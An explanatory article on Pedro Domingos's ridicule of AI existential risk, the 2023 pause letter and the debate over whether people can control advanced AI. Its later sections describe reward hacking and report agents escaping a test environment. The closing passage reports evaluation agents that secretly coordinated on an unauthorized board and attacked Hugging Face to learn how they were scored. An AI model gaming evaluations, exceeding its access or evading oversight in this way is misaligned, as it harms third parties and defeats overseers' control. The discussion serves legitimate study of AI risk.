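# Pedro Domingos's ridicule of AI existential risk and "doomers" on X

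## Who Pedro Domingos is and what he was mocking

Pedro Domingos is a machine-learning researcher from Lisbon and a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington. From 2022 to 2024 he mocked existential risk from AI on X (formerly Twitter), where he posts as @pmddomingos. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who take that possibility seriously are called "doomers", a mostly mocking name. Domingos also published a satirical novel, *2040*, in 2024.

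The jokes make little sense without some knowledge of Domingos's career and what the people he mocked had proposed.

### The researcher

Domingos earned his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, in 1997 and joined the University of Washington two years later. His best-known technical idea is the Markov logic network, which he and Matt Richardson published in 2006. It combines logic and probability, two traditions in AI that don't fit together easily. Logic can express general rules about objects and their relations, but a single exception makes a rule false. Probability handles exceptions well, but its simpler models can't easily express a rule about every object of a given kind.

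A Markov logic network is a list of logical formulas, each with a number attached, its weight. The probability of a possible state of the world $x$ is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

where $n_i(x)$ counts the cases in which formula $i$ holds in that world, $w_i$ is its weight, and $Z$ is a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Take the rule "friends of smokers smoke" and give it a weight of 1.5. A world with one more exception to the rule, and no other difference that the formulas pick up, is then about 4.5 times less probable ($e^{1.5}$), but it is still possible. Raise the weight towards infinity and exceptions become impossible, which is ordinary logic again.

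Domingos saw this as a step towards the overall goal of AI. In a 2009 essay, which his department (UW CSE) excerpted as *Solving AI*, he called for a new mathematical language to combine logic and probability. He thought the problem of building human-level intelligence was nowhere near solved, mostly because "no one is really trying to solve it".

*The Master Algorithm* (2015) presented the same ambition to general readers. Domingos divided machine learning into five schools, or "tribes", which he summarized in his slides for *Machine Learning and Intelligence*. Symbolists fill gaps in existing knowledge by working backwards from conclusions to the rules that would yield them. Connectionists emulate the brain, and their methods include deep learning, which is behind today's chatbots. A third tribe simulates evolution, keeping and recombining the candidates that perform best. Bayesians start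 with probabilities for competing hypotheses and adjust them as data come in, and analogizers look for similarities between new cases and old ones. The master algorithm of the title, which nobody has built, would unify all five and could learn anything that can be learned from data. In 2016 Bill Gates recommended the book and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is largely about how AI could destroy us, as the two books everyone should read to understand AI.

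Domingos is an insider in AI research. His university homepage, *Pedro Domingos*, lists more than 200 technical publications and two of the field's highest honours, the SIGKDD Innovation Award and the IJCAI John McCarthy Award. He also counts himself among the founders of several research areas, including adversarial learning, which studies how learning systems behave when an opponent changes tactics to fool them. This record explains why his posts could carry a tone of professional exasperation that an outsider's could not. It doesn't settle whether AI threatens human extinction, since researchers at least as eminent reached the opposite view.

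### Doubts from before ChatGPT

Domingos held this view for years before the alarm that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2015 the university's student newspaper interviewed him and his colleague Dan Weld, and the department summarised the interview in *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*. Both professors thought that people greatly exaggerated the danger of machines taking over. Domingos was already making a remark he would go on to repeat, that the trouble with computers isn't that they are getting too smart, but that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". The journalist Kevin Kwang (2018) opened an interview with him for Channel NewsAsia, in Singapore, with a version of the same remark.

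The joke had a serious point. Software was already helping to decide who got a loan and who went to jail, and Domingos worried about the bad decisions it made because it lacked understanding. Unlike the joke, the 2015 summary concedes that "strong" AI, which would have general intelligence, would require safeguards, though the two professors thought it was a long way off.

Domingos set out the position at length in *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, published in Scientific American in September 2018. He wrote that machines were unlikely to enslave or exterminate anyone because "they have no will of their own". He argued that people give machines their goals, that those goals stay fixed as the machines get better at reaching them, and that people can check the results. He thought the fear came from projecting human traits such as volition and consciousness onto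 software, a habit that Hollywood encourages. His main worry was misuse by the humans in charge. He expected AI to empower criminals as much as anyone else and wanted "AI police" to catch them, and he thought an authoritarian government could use it to watch and restrain people as never before.

Domingos did see some dangers in AI. One passage of the essay comes close to the other camp's favourite argument. He warned that AIs are liable to give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, so one should think twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs. Others had built a theory of catastrophe on this problem, which he treated as a practical nuisance.

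### Paperclips and Yudkowsky

The paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom described in 2003, is the most famous statement of that theory and is easy to laugh at. Suppose someone tells an extremely capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI can make more if it gets more metal, factories and electricity, and it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then make fewer. The instruction includes no stopping point and nothing about the value of people, and the AI eventually turns everything within reach into paperclips or the means of making them.

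Bostrom deliberately gave the machine in his paperclip thought experiment a trivial goal, to show that intelligence and sensible goals, which usually go together in humans, can be separated. A system could be superb at reaching goals and still have a worthless one. The thought experiment is also meant to illustrate that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. The machine isn't malicious or rebellious, and its goal never changes. It has no will of its own in exactly the sense that Domingos found reassuring, so his 2018 essay doesn't by itself answer the thought experiment.

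Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, drew the bleakest conclusion from this line of thought. He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

Yudkowsky argues that engineers could in principle make an AI that cares about people, but nobody knows how, so the default is one that doesn't. An indifferent AI could still kill people, because it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else. Humanity would lose any contest with it as surely as a ten-year-old loses to a top chess program. Keeping the AI inside a computer wouldn't help for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, which would let it affect the physical world. Engineers in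 other fields learn from their failures, but in his view the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious.

Yudkowsky wanted to halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted to close the big computing clusters and cap computing power, with the limit falling over time. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later he added a note saying he meant conventional force, used even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He didn't expect any government to adopt the plan.

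### p(doom)

How likely is all this? People in the field condense their answer into a single number, p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the expression in 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky's ideas had a large following. For years it was half a joke among insiders. It spread in 2023, and by October 2026 it was familiar enough for Etzioni and Weld (2026), in *The colorful and cranky language of the AI era*, to define it for newspaper readers alongside "AI slop" and "deepfakes". (This is the same Dan Weld who had shared the 2015 interview with Domingos.)

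Yudkowsky's answer is above 95%, while Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put his below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. Some of that gap is real disagreement, and some of it is vagueness, since people rarely say what time period they mean, whether they are assuming that someone builds superhuman AI, or what counts as doom.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would lead, within 100 years, to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The median better reflects the typical researcher, and it means that at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. The survey shows that some worry was normal in Domingos's own profession when he was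 making his jokes, though it doesn't show that the danger was real or what researchers think now.

### The spring of 2023

For most of its history this argument took place among specialists, and it was already bitter. It became public within about ten weeks. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, the "pause letter", on its website. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI development could continue. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

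More than 1,000 people had signed the letter alongside Elon Musk when Perrigo (2023) reported on it in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. They included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and some distinguished AI academics. The letter raised concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace us. This range matters for judging the ridicule that followed, because a signatory could care about the first two and hardly at all about the third. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claims made for deep learning, signed and spoke to Perrigo about both near-term and long-term risks.

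*Should AI research be paused?*, a write-up of Domingos's appearance on the London Futurists Podcast, sorts the participants in the debate into three camps. Domingos, LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known machine-learning researcher, opposed any pause because they thought the threat was not yet great and the benefits of advanced AI outweighed it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, sided with Musk and others who wanted a six-month pause. Yudkowsky wanted a relentlessly enforced ban until someone could assure safety, however long that took. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, though he called it better than nothing.

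Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It is only one sentence long because David Krueger, the researcher who suggested the idea, wanted a text that people could endorse without agreeing on a policy. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose name had appeared on the pause letter and then disappeared from it, signed this one. Much of the distrust of these warnings had nothing to do with Domingos's reasons. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that some of those warning about AI had invested billions in the companies building it,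 and others suspected that the companies gained from making their products sound so powerful.

### Who counts as a doomer

Before it was applied to AI, "doomer" meant someone fatalistic about problems such as overpopulation or peak oil. In the narrow AI sense, which TechTarget gives, doomers are an especially extreme subset of the people concerned about existential risk, with Yudkowsky as the leading example. In the broad sense, the word covers anyone who thinks the risk deserves serious attention, including someone who puts it at 5%. People use it as an insult more often than they use it to describe themselves, and insults tend to be applied more broadly over time.

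AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* points out that the term also conflates how likely someone thinks catastrophe is with what that person wants done about it. One person might see a 10% chance of extinction as grounds for a worldwide ban, and another might see it as grounds for more research. Many so-called doomers are also optimistic about technology other than AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has proposed separate names based on p(doom), though they haven't been widely adopted. They are "AGI risk fractionalists" below 2%, "AGI-wary" from about 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" up to 80% and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with the full range of an adult human's cognitive abilities.) On this scale, the median researcher in the 2023 survey is AGI-wary and Yudkowsky is AGI-grim.

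The word "doomer" is still in use. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni (2026) put it in quotation marks in the title of *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, about the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The two had just debated whether the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error. They disagreed on this but agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

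Mockery of people who are certain that everyone will die, or who would bomb a data centre, fits Yudkowsky's published views fairly well. Because "doomers" has a double meaning, the mockery also applies to Russell, who had asked for a six-month pause, and Bengio, who in July 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%.

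## The posts, their comic forms and their reception

Domingos's jokes about AI risk are rarely longer than a sentence, and most condense an opinion he defended at length elsewhere. People who shared them seldom included the dates, and no post of his with a traceable source mentions Yudkowsky, p(doom) or the paperclip maximizer. The jokes on record vary considerably in form.

### An April Fools' joke, released early

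The pause letter came out in the last days of March 2023. *Should AI research be paused?* records that Domingos tweeted it was an April Fools' joke that had appeared "a few days early due to a glitch".

The tweet is a mock news item in the flat style of a company explaining a mishap. The signatories feared software that nobody could control, and Domingos blamed their letter on one of the most ordinary software failures, something going live on the wrong day. He doesn't argue that the letter is mistaken, but leaves the reader to infer that nobody serious could have meant it.

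Domingos explained his objections to the letter on the London Futurists Podcast. He thought the alarm was out of all proportion to what AI could do, since he was sure that GPT-4 and its rivals were nowhere near AGI. He could forgive lay people for missing this, but he was shocked that real experts had signed. He also ridiculed the idea that chatbots would soon wreck civilization by flooding the internet with misinformation or destroying every job. (The letter raised these possibilities as questions about what we should allow, not as forecasts.) He found it laughable that experts and regulators were supposed to make AI safe beyond reasonable doubt in six months, when the internet is more than half a century old and we still don't agree on how to regulate it.

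The same doubt about six months had led Yudkowsky to demand an indefinite ban. It led Domingos to laugh at the whole idea.

Many others also mocked the letter that week. By 30 March, Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, had sorted the critics into five groups with conflicting reasons. The linguist Emily Bender accused the letter's authors of "unhinged A.I. hype" that helped companies sell their products. The German tech critic Jürgen Geuter thought they had read too much science fiction and too little about political economy. Andrew Ng's worry was nearly the opposite of Bender's. He called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it, and he expected them to do damage by halting technologies they didn't understand.

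A reader who enjoyed the April Fools' joke might have agreed with Domingos about very little. Domingos shared Bender's view that the letter made current systems sound much more capable than they were, but he was closer to Ng on policy. Bender agreed with some of the letter's requests and wanted policymakers to look at how companies use technology to concentrate power.

### Too stupid, and already in charge

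Domingos's best-known line, that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world, is about eight years older than the letter. It appears in *The Master Algorithm* and in his interviews.

The aphorism reverses the familiar fear that computers will get too smart and take over. It keeps the takeover but blames it on computers being too stupid, and moves it into the past. A reader who expects reassurance learns that the dreaded event has already happened and was rather dull. The meaning of "take over" also changes, from machines seizing control against our wishes to our handing them decisions about loans and prison sentences, which we could in principle take back.

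The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeated the line in her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). She wrote that Domingos had put it "so memorably", according to the extracts in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*. She was sympathetic to his view. She thought superintelligence belonged "far down the list" of near-term worries because even the best systems of the time were brittle, meaning that they made errors when the input differed too much from the examples they had learned from.

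Another extract from the book, originally from the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, is a more exact version of the same thought. A machine can make many good decisions and then fail badly on a rare event that was missing from its training data. "Stupid" in this sense means that a good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how the machine will handle strange ones. This kind of stupidity is more worrying because it is hard to notice before it does harm.

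Mitchell and Domingos drew different lessons from this. Mitchell's main short-term worry was that people would give such systems too much autonomy without understanding their limits, and she wanted humans to stay involved wherever reliability was critical. Domingos said on the podcast that we assume GPT-4 is smart because it has read the entire web, and a person who had done that would be smart. He thought it was stupid, and wanted it improved until it could make good judgements about loans and prison.

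That turns the aphorism into an argument against the pause letter, though he hadn't written it for that purpose. If the danger is that machines are stupid, a pause would prolong it. But someone can accept the joke and still favour a pause on the grounds, suggested by Mitchell's remarks, that a machine shouldn't do a job until it can do it well enough.

### Forecasts that make fun of forecasting

Journalists and podcasters constantly ask AI researchers when AGI will arrive. Domingos's stock answer is "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude", which means anywhere from ten years to a thousand. The answer has the form of a careful scientific estimate, with a central value and a margin of error, but it deliberately contains almost no information. He thinks science moves in bursts separated by long fallow periods, and that nobody can say how long the next fallow period will last.

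On the same podcast, he granted that AGI could conceivably arrive within ten years, but thought this about as likely as being struck by lightning, which he doesn't worry about.

Taken literally, the two remarks imply very different probabilities. Someone who offers ten years as the lower end of a plausible range normally gives it a chance of at least a few per cent. An American's chance of being struck by lightning is around one in a million per year, or about one in 100,000 over a decade, which is at least a thousand times smaller. Domingos presumably meant neither remark as a calculation, but the difference matters to anyone deciding how much to prepare, and joking let him avoid choosing between them. He did say in earnest that some people, though not a majority, should be thinking about existential risk from AGI, a concession he leaves out of his one-liners.

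Quotewise, a website that collects quotations, attributes to Domingos the remark that doomers have a problem, because people find the doom scenarios increasingly "far-fetched" as they get used to AI. The site gives no date or original source, so it is unclear what event, if any, prompted the remark. With mock sympathy, Domingos treats fear of AI as a product of ignorance that will fade as people use chatbots to write emails and see them make silly mistakes.

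This claim is about how the scenarios seem to people, which pollsters could check, more than about the scenarios themselves. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried about systems far more capable than the ones people were getting used to, and familiarity with a weak system may be a poor guide to a strong one.

No traceable post by Domingos compares the doomers to a religion or a cult, though other critics often made that comparison. Some people who worried about AI risk made the same joke about their opponents. In May 2023 Yudkowsky asked for a name, as short as "doomer" and no ruder, for people who think nothing can go wrong with AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, suggested "Faithers".

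### The novel

Domingos's 2024 novel, *2040: A Silicon Valley Satire*, uses the same humour to make fun of American politics and start-up culture. In the novel, an AI called PresiBot is running for president of the United States. The start-up behind it is called KumbAI, a pun on the campfire song "Kumbaya".

The premise is close to the "too stupid" aphorism. PresiBot gets near the White House because people put it forward, for the usual reasons of money and power, not because it escaped from a laboratory or outwitted its makers. Domingos found this kind of takeover believable, and he laughs mainly at the people selling and buying the machine. A novel also let him follow a silly idea through to its consequences, which a tweet doesn't allow. Bostrom's paperclip story works in much the same way, with an absurd instruction and a machine that carries it out.

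### Accusations of attacking a straw man

The people who answered Domingos mostly complained that he was mocking a position they didn't hold. In *Roman Leventov's Shortform*, Leventov responded to a video interview Domingos gave to the channel Machine Learning Street Talk. He found it "sad to see" that Domingos and the interviewer had reduced the problem to utility maximization, in which an AI assigns a score to every possible outcome and always picks the action with the highest expected score. The paperclip maximizer is an exaggerated example whose score is the number of paperclips. Leventov called this model dated and said that users of LessWrong, the site most associated with it, considered it refuted, citing a highly upvoted post there as evidence.

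Leventov, who wasn't a hostile critic, said he disagreed with the usual "alignment" framing for reasons quite similar to Domingos's, and he preferred to talk about "AI safety". His evidence is weaker than it sounds, because upvotes show only that many readers liked a post. The community's most prominent member can still go on using the idea that the post refutes.

Yudkowsky kept using the paperclip maximizer, though he thought outsiders had misunderstood it. In a 2023 exchange with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he described it as a deliberately simplified example, like the frictionless surfaces in a physics textbook. He meant it to illustrate rules that apply to many possible goals, but he suspected that people had taken it as a warning about machines with one very simple goal. He said his own desires weren't simple, yet he would still like to use every galaxy within reach. If he is right about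 the misunderstanding, jokes about paperclips don't refute the general argument.

Yudkowsky was sharper with people who thought the doomers were afraid of existing chatbots. When a critic of OpenAI attacked the "narrative" that current open models threaten humanity, he replied that there was no such narrative and that people were inventing convenient straw men. His reply is also relevant to the April Fools' joke, because Domingos's first complaint about the pause letter was that current systems didn't justify the alarm. That complaint is fair enough as a response to the letter, which called for action within months and cited propaganda and jobs, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who was worried about what the laboratories would build next.

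### Who made the debate so bad-tempered?

On 30 March 2023, a reporter at a White House briefing quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. Two months later, after the Statement on AI Risk came out, the question came up again and nobody laughed. Paul Crowley, a long-standing member of the LessWrong community, thought that critics who had offered "nothing but snark and belittling" would now have to change their approach. Domingos continued to ridicule the idea of existential risk, and published the novel in 2024.

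*Should AI research be paused?* describes the people on all sides as largely smart and well-intentioned. But the debate about the letter had become ill-tempered, which probably made it harder for them to understand each other. Domingos accepted that the debate had become ill-tempered, but blamed the signatories for inflaming it with what he considered outlandish claims. He also said that the quarrel within AI was old and had been acrimonious well before the letter.

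Others shared his sense that the warnings had become excessive. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that prestigious outlets had adopted the tabloids' scaremongering, and that within days the demand had gone from a six-month pause to bombing data centres. The timing is about right, but different people made the two demands. Yudkowsky, who wrote about airstrikes, had refused to sign the pause letter. Techdirt also wrongly presented the airstrike line as the title of his TIME essay. If the outlandish claims Domingos had in mind included airstrikes, he was blaming the letter's signatories for an essay by someone who had not signed it.

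People who worried about AI objected to how sceptics argued. Alyssa Vance wrote in the spring of 2023 that safety advocates had spent years setting out their case in detail, while most sceptics had stuck to name-calling, amateur psychoanalysis and "Twitter dunks". Vance then counted about a dozen replies that did this and none that seriously tried to refute the case, but added that serious refutations existed. A dozen angry replies to a provocative tweet are a small sample. The charge also fits Domingos poorly, because he had published his argument in *Scientific American* five years earlier and went on podcasts to defend it, though someone who saw only his tweets would have had no way of knowing that.

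Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk, thought years of ridicule had made his colleagues too timid, so that they would warn of human extinction and then recommend only a few risk assessments. If he was right, the ridicule influenced policy whether or not the critics had the better argument.

But the rudeness came from both sides. Andrew Critch had signed the pause letter early and put p(doom) at about 80%, so he had no obvious reason to make excuses for the sceptics. He recalled that LeCun used to give thoughtful and reasonable opinions about AI, but that his arguments got much worse after numerous AI safety experts treated him very rudely. Critch blamed the experts, and feared the same would happen with the heads of the AI companies. This is one person's impression, but it supports Domingos's point that the hostility was already there.

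Domingos's reply explains why he felt entitled to joke but doesn't address the complaint that the jokes made people less willing to listen. Someone who has signed a letter about the future of civilization, and then sees him joke that it was a mistimed prank, is unlikely to ask him for his reasons.

### Anthropic and its warnings

In November 2025 Domingos joked about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertising how unsafe its product is. Here the joke is a charge of inconsistency. Companies normally advertise that a product is safe and put its dangers in the small print, and Anthropic seemed to be doing the reverse.

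One joke is weak evidence that Domingos had shifted his targets from doomers to AI companies, and his novel had already mocked a start-up the year before. By the time of the joke, though, some of the most prominent warnings were coming from the companies themselves, so he could mock doomers and companies at once.

The joke was also old. When the heads of three leading laboratories signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, someone on Twitter joked that the pitch to investors was to get in on the ground floor of an extinction-level event. The journalist Dylan Matthews told nearly the same joke, in which the cunning plan was to raise money for an already successful company by announcing that it might kill everyone. His purpose was the opposite, to mock people who believed that the warnings were a sales technique.

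In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) set out the serious version of that reply after the companies had begun calling for coordination to slow AI down. He rejected three theories about what they stood to gain: that they were hyping the product, distracting people from nearer harms, or hoping for rules that only a few big firms could satisfy. He argued that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without a stake are just as concerned. He cited a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, which is also hard to reconcile with Domingos's line about familiarity.

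Alexander makes a strong case that the companies didn't make up the danger, but he doesn't clear them of inconsistency. If Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that AI could escape human control, their decision to build it is harder to explain.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared in 2026 in response to Anthropic's stock market flotation, makes roughly the same accusation. It describes a company that warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The title is a pun in Domingos's style. The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute. Soares thinks the danger is real and the company shouldn't be adding to it, while Domingos concludes from the same inconsistency that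 a company that keeps selling the product can't be very frightened of it.

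## The argument behind the jokes and the replies to it

Domingos doesn't fear extinction, mainly because he thinks AGI is a long way off and that people will still control it when it comes, since they set its goals and can check its work. He worries more about software that is too stupid for the decisions people hand it, and about criminals and bad governments, who will go on improving their AI whatever anyone else does. In *Should AI research be paused?* he compares a pause to a rule that police can never get better cars while criminals' cars keep getting faster.

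Domingos made the same argument on television in reply to Connor Leahy, who had told the same interviewer that AI might doom humanity within a year. TRT World's *Pedro Domingos is the AI expert urging us to calm down* summarizes his answer as saying that AI is a tool that extends human abilities and that we control its power.

Domingos wants people to study existential risk, but he isn't sure how much they will achieve, because he thinks AGI will probably be so unlike today's AI that their preparations could turn out to be useless. The strength of this argument depends on when AGI arrives and whether it develops from today's methods.

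### How far away is AGI?

A person who has seen a couple of pictures of one breed of dog can recognize many other breeds as dogs. Domingos said in 2023 that none of his five tribes had a clear path to learning like that, and he thought even a system combining all their techniques would fall short of AGI. He also thought the rush into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, made success less likely because almost everyone was trying the same thing. In *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It* (2024), he and Casado still doubted that ever more computing power was the answer, and predicted that reaching AGI wouldn't take anything like a trillion dollars.

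Official figures show how far apart his two remarks about timing are, the forecast of "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude" and the comparison of AGI within ten years to being struck by lightning. The National Weather Service estimates that lightning kills 27 people and injures 243 in an average year, out of 330 million Americans:

$$\frac{27+243}{330{,}000{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}222{,}000}\ \text{per year}\approx\frac{1}{122{,}000}\ \text{over ten years}$$

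That is about 0.0008%. If the hundred-year forecast means Domingos was 95% sure AGI would take between ten and a thousand years, with the other 5% split evenly between sooner and later, then he gave AGI within ten years a 2.5% chance. That is about 3,000 times the chance of being struck.

By late 2026 even a relative sceptic was giving much higher odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) hosted Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. They discussed a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research so quickly that it soon produces systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave this a better than even chance of happening within about three years. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, gave it 10 to 20%. That is 12,000 to 24,000 times the lightning figure, for an outcome more extreme than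 AGI and in much less time than Domingos's ten years. Patel had already shortened his own forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, though earlier in the year he had thought this was at least most of a decade away.

Patel changed his mind because of mathematical results, which, unlike forecasts, are not just opinions. He says that models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that models in 2024 could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which its agents had found in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research should be even easier to automate than mathematics, because laboratories mostly want to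 know whether a new training recipe works and care little about why.

Some of Domingos's doubts still have support. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also grants that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work, which is close to the point about the dogs. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, 17 years after the podcast, which is within Domingos's range but near its early end.

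The hundred-year forecast may still prove right, largely because its range is so wide. The lightning comparison is much harder to defend, even on Domingos's own premises. If AGI needs a new idea, and nobody can predict when a new idea will come, then nobody could have known that the chance of it coming within a decade was less than 1 in 100,000.

Domingos also wrote in his Scientific American essay that the laws of physics limit the power of computers and that progress in AI will eventually plateau. This is surely true, but the plateau could be far above human intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently permits human intelligence in a small, low-power machine, and nothing suggests that this is the most it permits.

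### Can people check what they can't do?

Domingos's argument about control is meant to hold however soon AGI arrives. It goes roughly like this:

1. People write the objective function, the formula that says what the system should maximize, and add constraints such as the rules of the road.
2. The system looks for ways to score well. It may develop sub-goals that nobody chose, but it discards solutions that don't advance the main goal.
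3. People continually check what it produces and look for broken constraints.
4. Checking is far easier than solving, so people can supervise a system that is far better than they are at solving.

He concludes that "powerful AI does not imply loss of control by us humans".

The fourth step is the familiar idea in computer science that a solution can be much easier to check than to find. A timetable that depends on 50 yes-or-no choices has $2^{50}$ possible versions, about a quadrillion, and each extra choice doubles the number. Finding one that suits everybody may be hopeless by hand, but anyone can check in a few minutes whether a finished timetable puts two classes in the same room at the same time.

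A mathematical result in 2026 confirmed this. OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow came with a computer-checked proof. The checker for such a proof is a fairly simple program that goes through it line by line, and the result doesn't depend on how clever or trustworthy the author is. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is much less work than finding the proof.

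But the checker covers only the proof. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous work, and a correct proof doesn't guarantee that nothing bad happened during it. Domingos partly anticipated this when he speculated that most humans might one day work full-time checking that AI systems still follow their objective functions, so he seems not to have expected checking to be easy.

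Much important work also has no equivalent of a proof checker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, where guessing would have got 50%. In a rerun in November 2026, Sarah Wang found two newer models near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra below it. These results count against having AI do the checking. Domingos wanted people to do it, so the estimate for humans, 77%, is more relevant to his argument. That is still far from the certainty of a proof checker, even though a research proposal is only a few pages long.

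A system may also learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the job, a problem called reward hacking that is much older than chatbots. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap. The researchers had written the objective function, as Domingos says people do, but it didn't match what they wanted. They noticed at once and fixed it, as he would expect.

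Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, fears that people won't always notice reward hacks. Rewarding a system for work that looks good can train it to make bad work look good, and this gets harder to catch as the system improves. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than 50% chance of letting us control superintelligence, and he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%. That estimate is a judgement and can't be derived from the bicycle example or any other evidence. The mechanism behind his concern is well documented, though, and it applies to the third step of Domingos's argument, a step Domingos needs.

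The goal a system ends up with can also differ from the one people train it for. London Futurists' *Against pausing AI research*, the notes to Domingos's podcast interview, gives an example on each side. Humans bred wolves into dogs that pose no threat to us, so selecting for the behaviour you want can work. But evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and we invented contraception. The dog example is reassuring only up to a point, because breeders can see how a dog behaves and dogs don't try to work out what the breeder wants, as an AI system might.

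Roman Leventov disputed the picture of AI behind the argument. He called utility maximization a dated idea and complained that Domingos had missed a question about instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps. Domingos answered that paperclip maximization was silly. Leventov agreed, but said that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on it and would appear in any reasonable agent design, including the one proposed by LeCun, Domingos's ally against the pause. Leventov also rejected Domingos's description of AIs as "merely tools".

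Leventov asserts this more than he argues for it, and his own preferred theory counts practically everything as an agent, which makes it less alarming that AI is one. But the general worry doesn't depend on the paperclip example, as Yudkowsky also said. He also noticed that Domingos had partly conceded the point about objective functions. Domingos had said that AIs should spend half their time maximizing their utility function and half learning what it should be, which implies that writing down the goal isn't enough.

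### Harm from too much intelligence

In June 2023, Domingos wrote in the Portuguese weekly Expresso that, as far as he knew, "AI that is excessively intelligent" had never done any damage, while AI with too little intelligence had done immeasurable damage. The passage appears in English in *Professor at the UWashington says that the biggest risk of artificial intelligence*. His claim was reasonable at the time, but it was weak evidence about the future because no excessively intelligent AI existed to do any damage.

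The best test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

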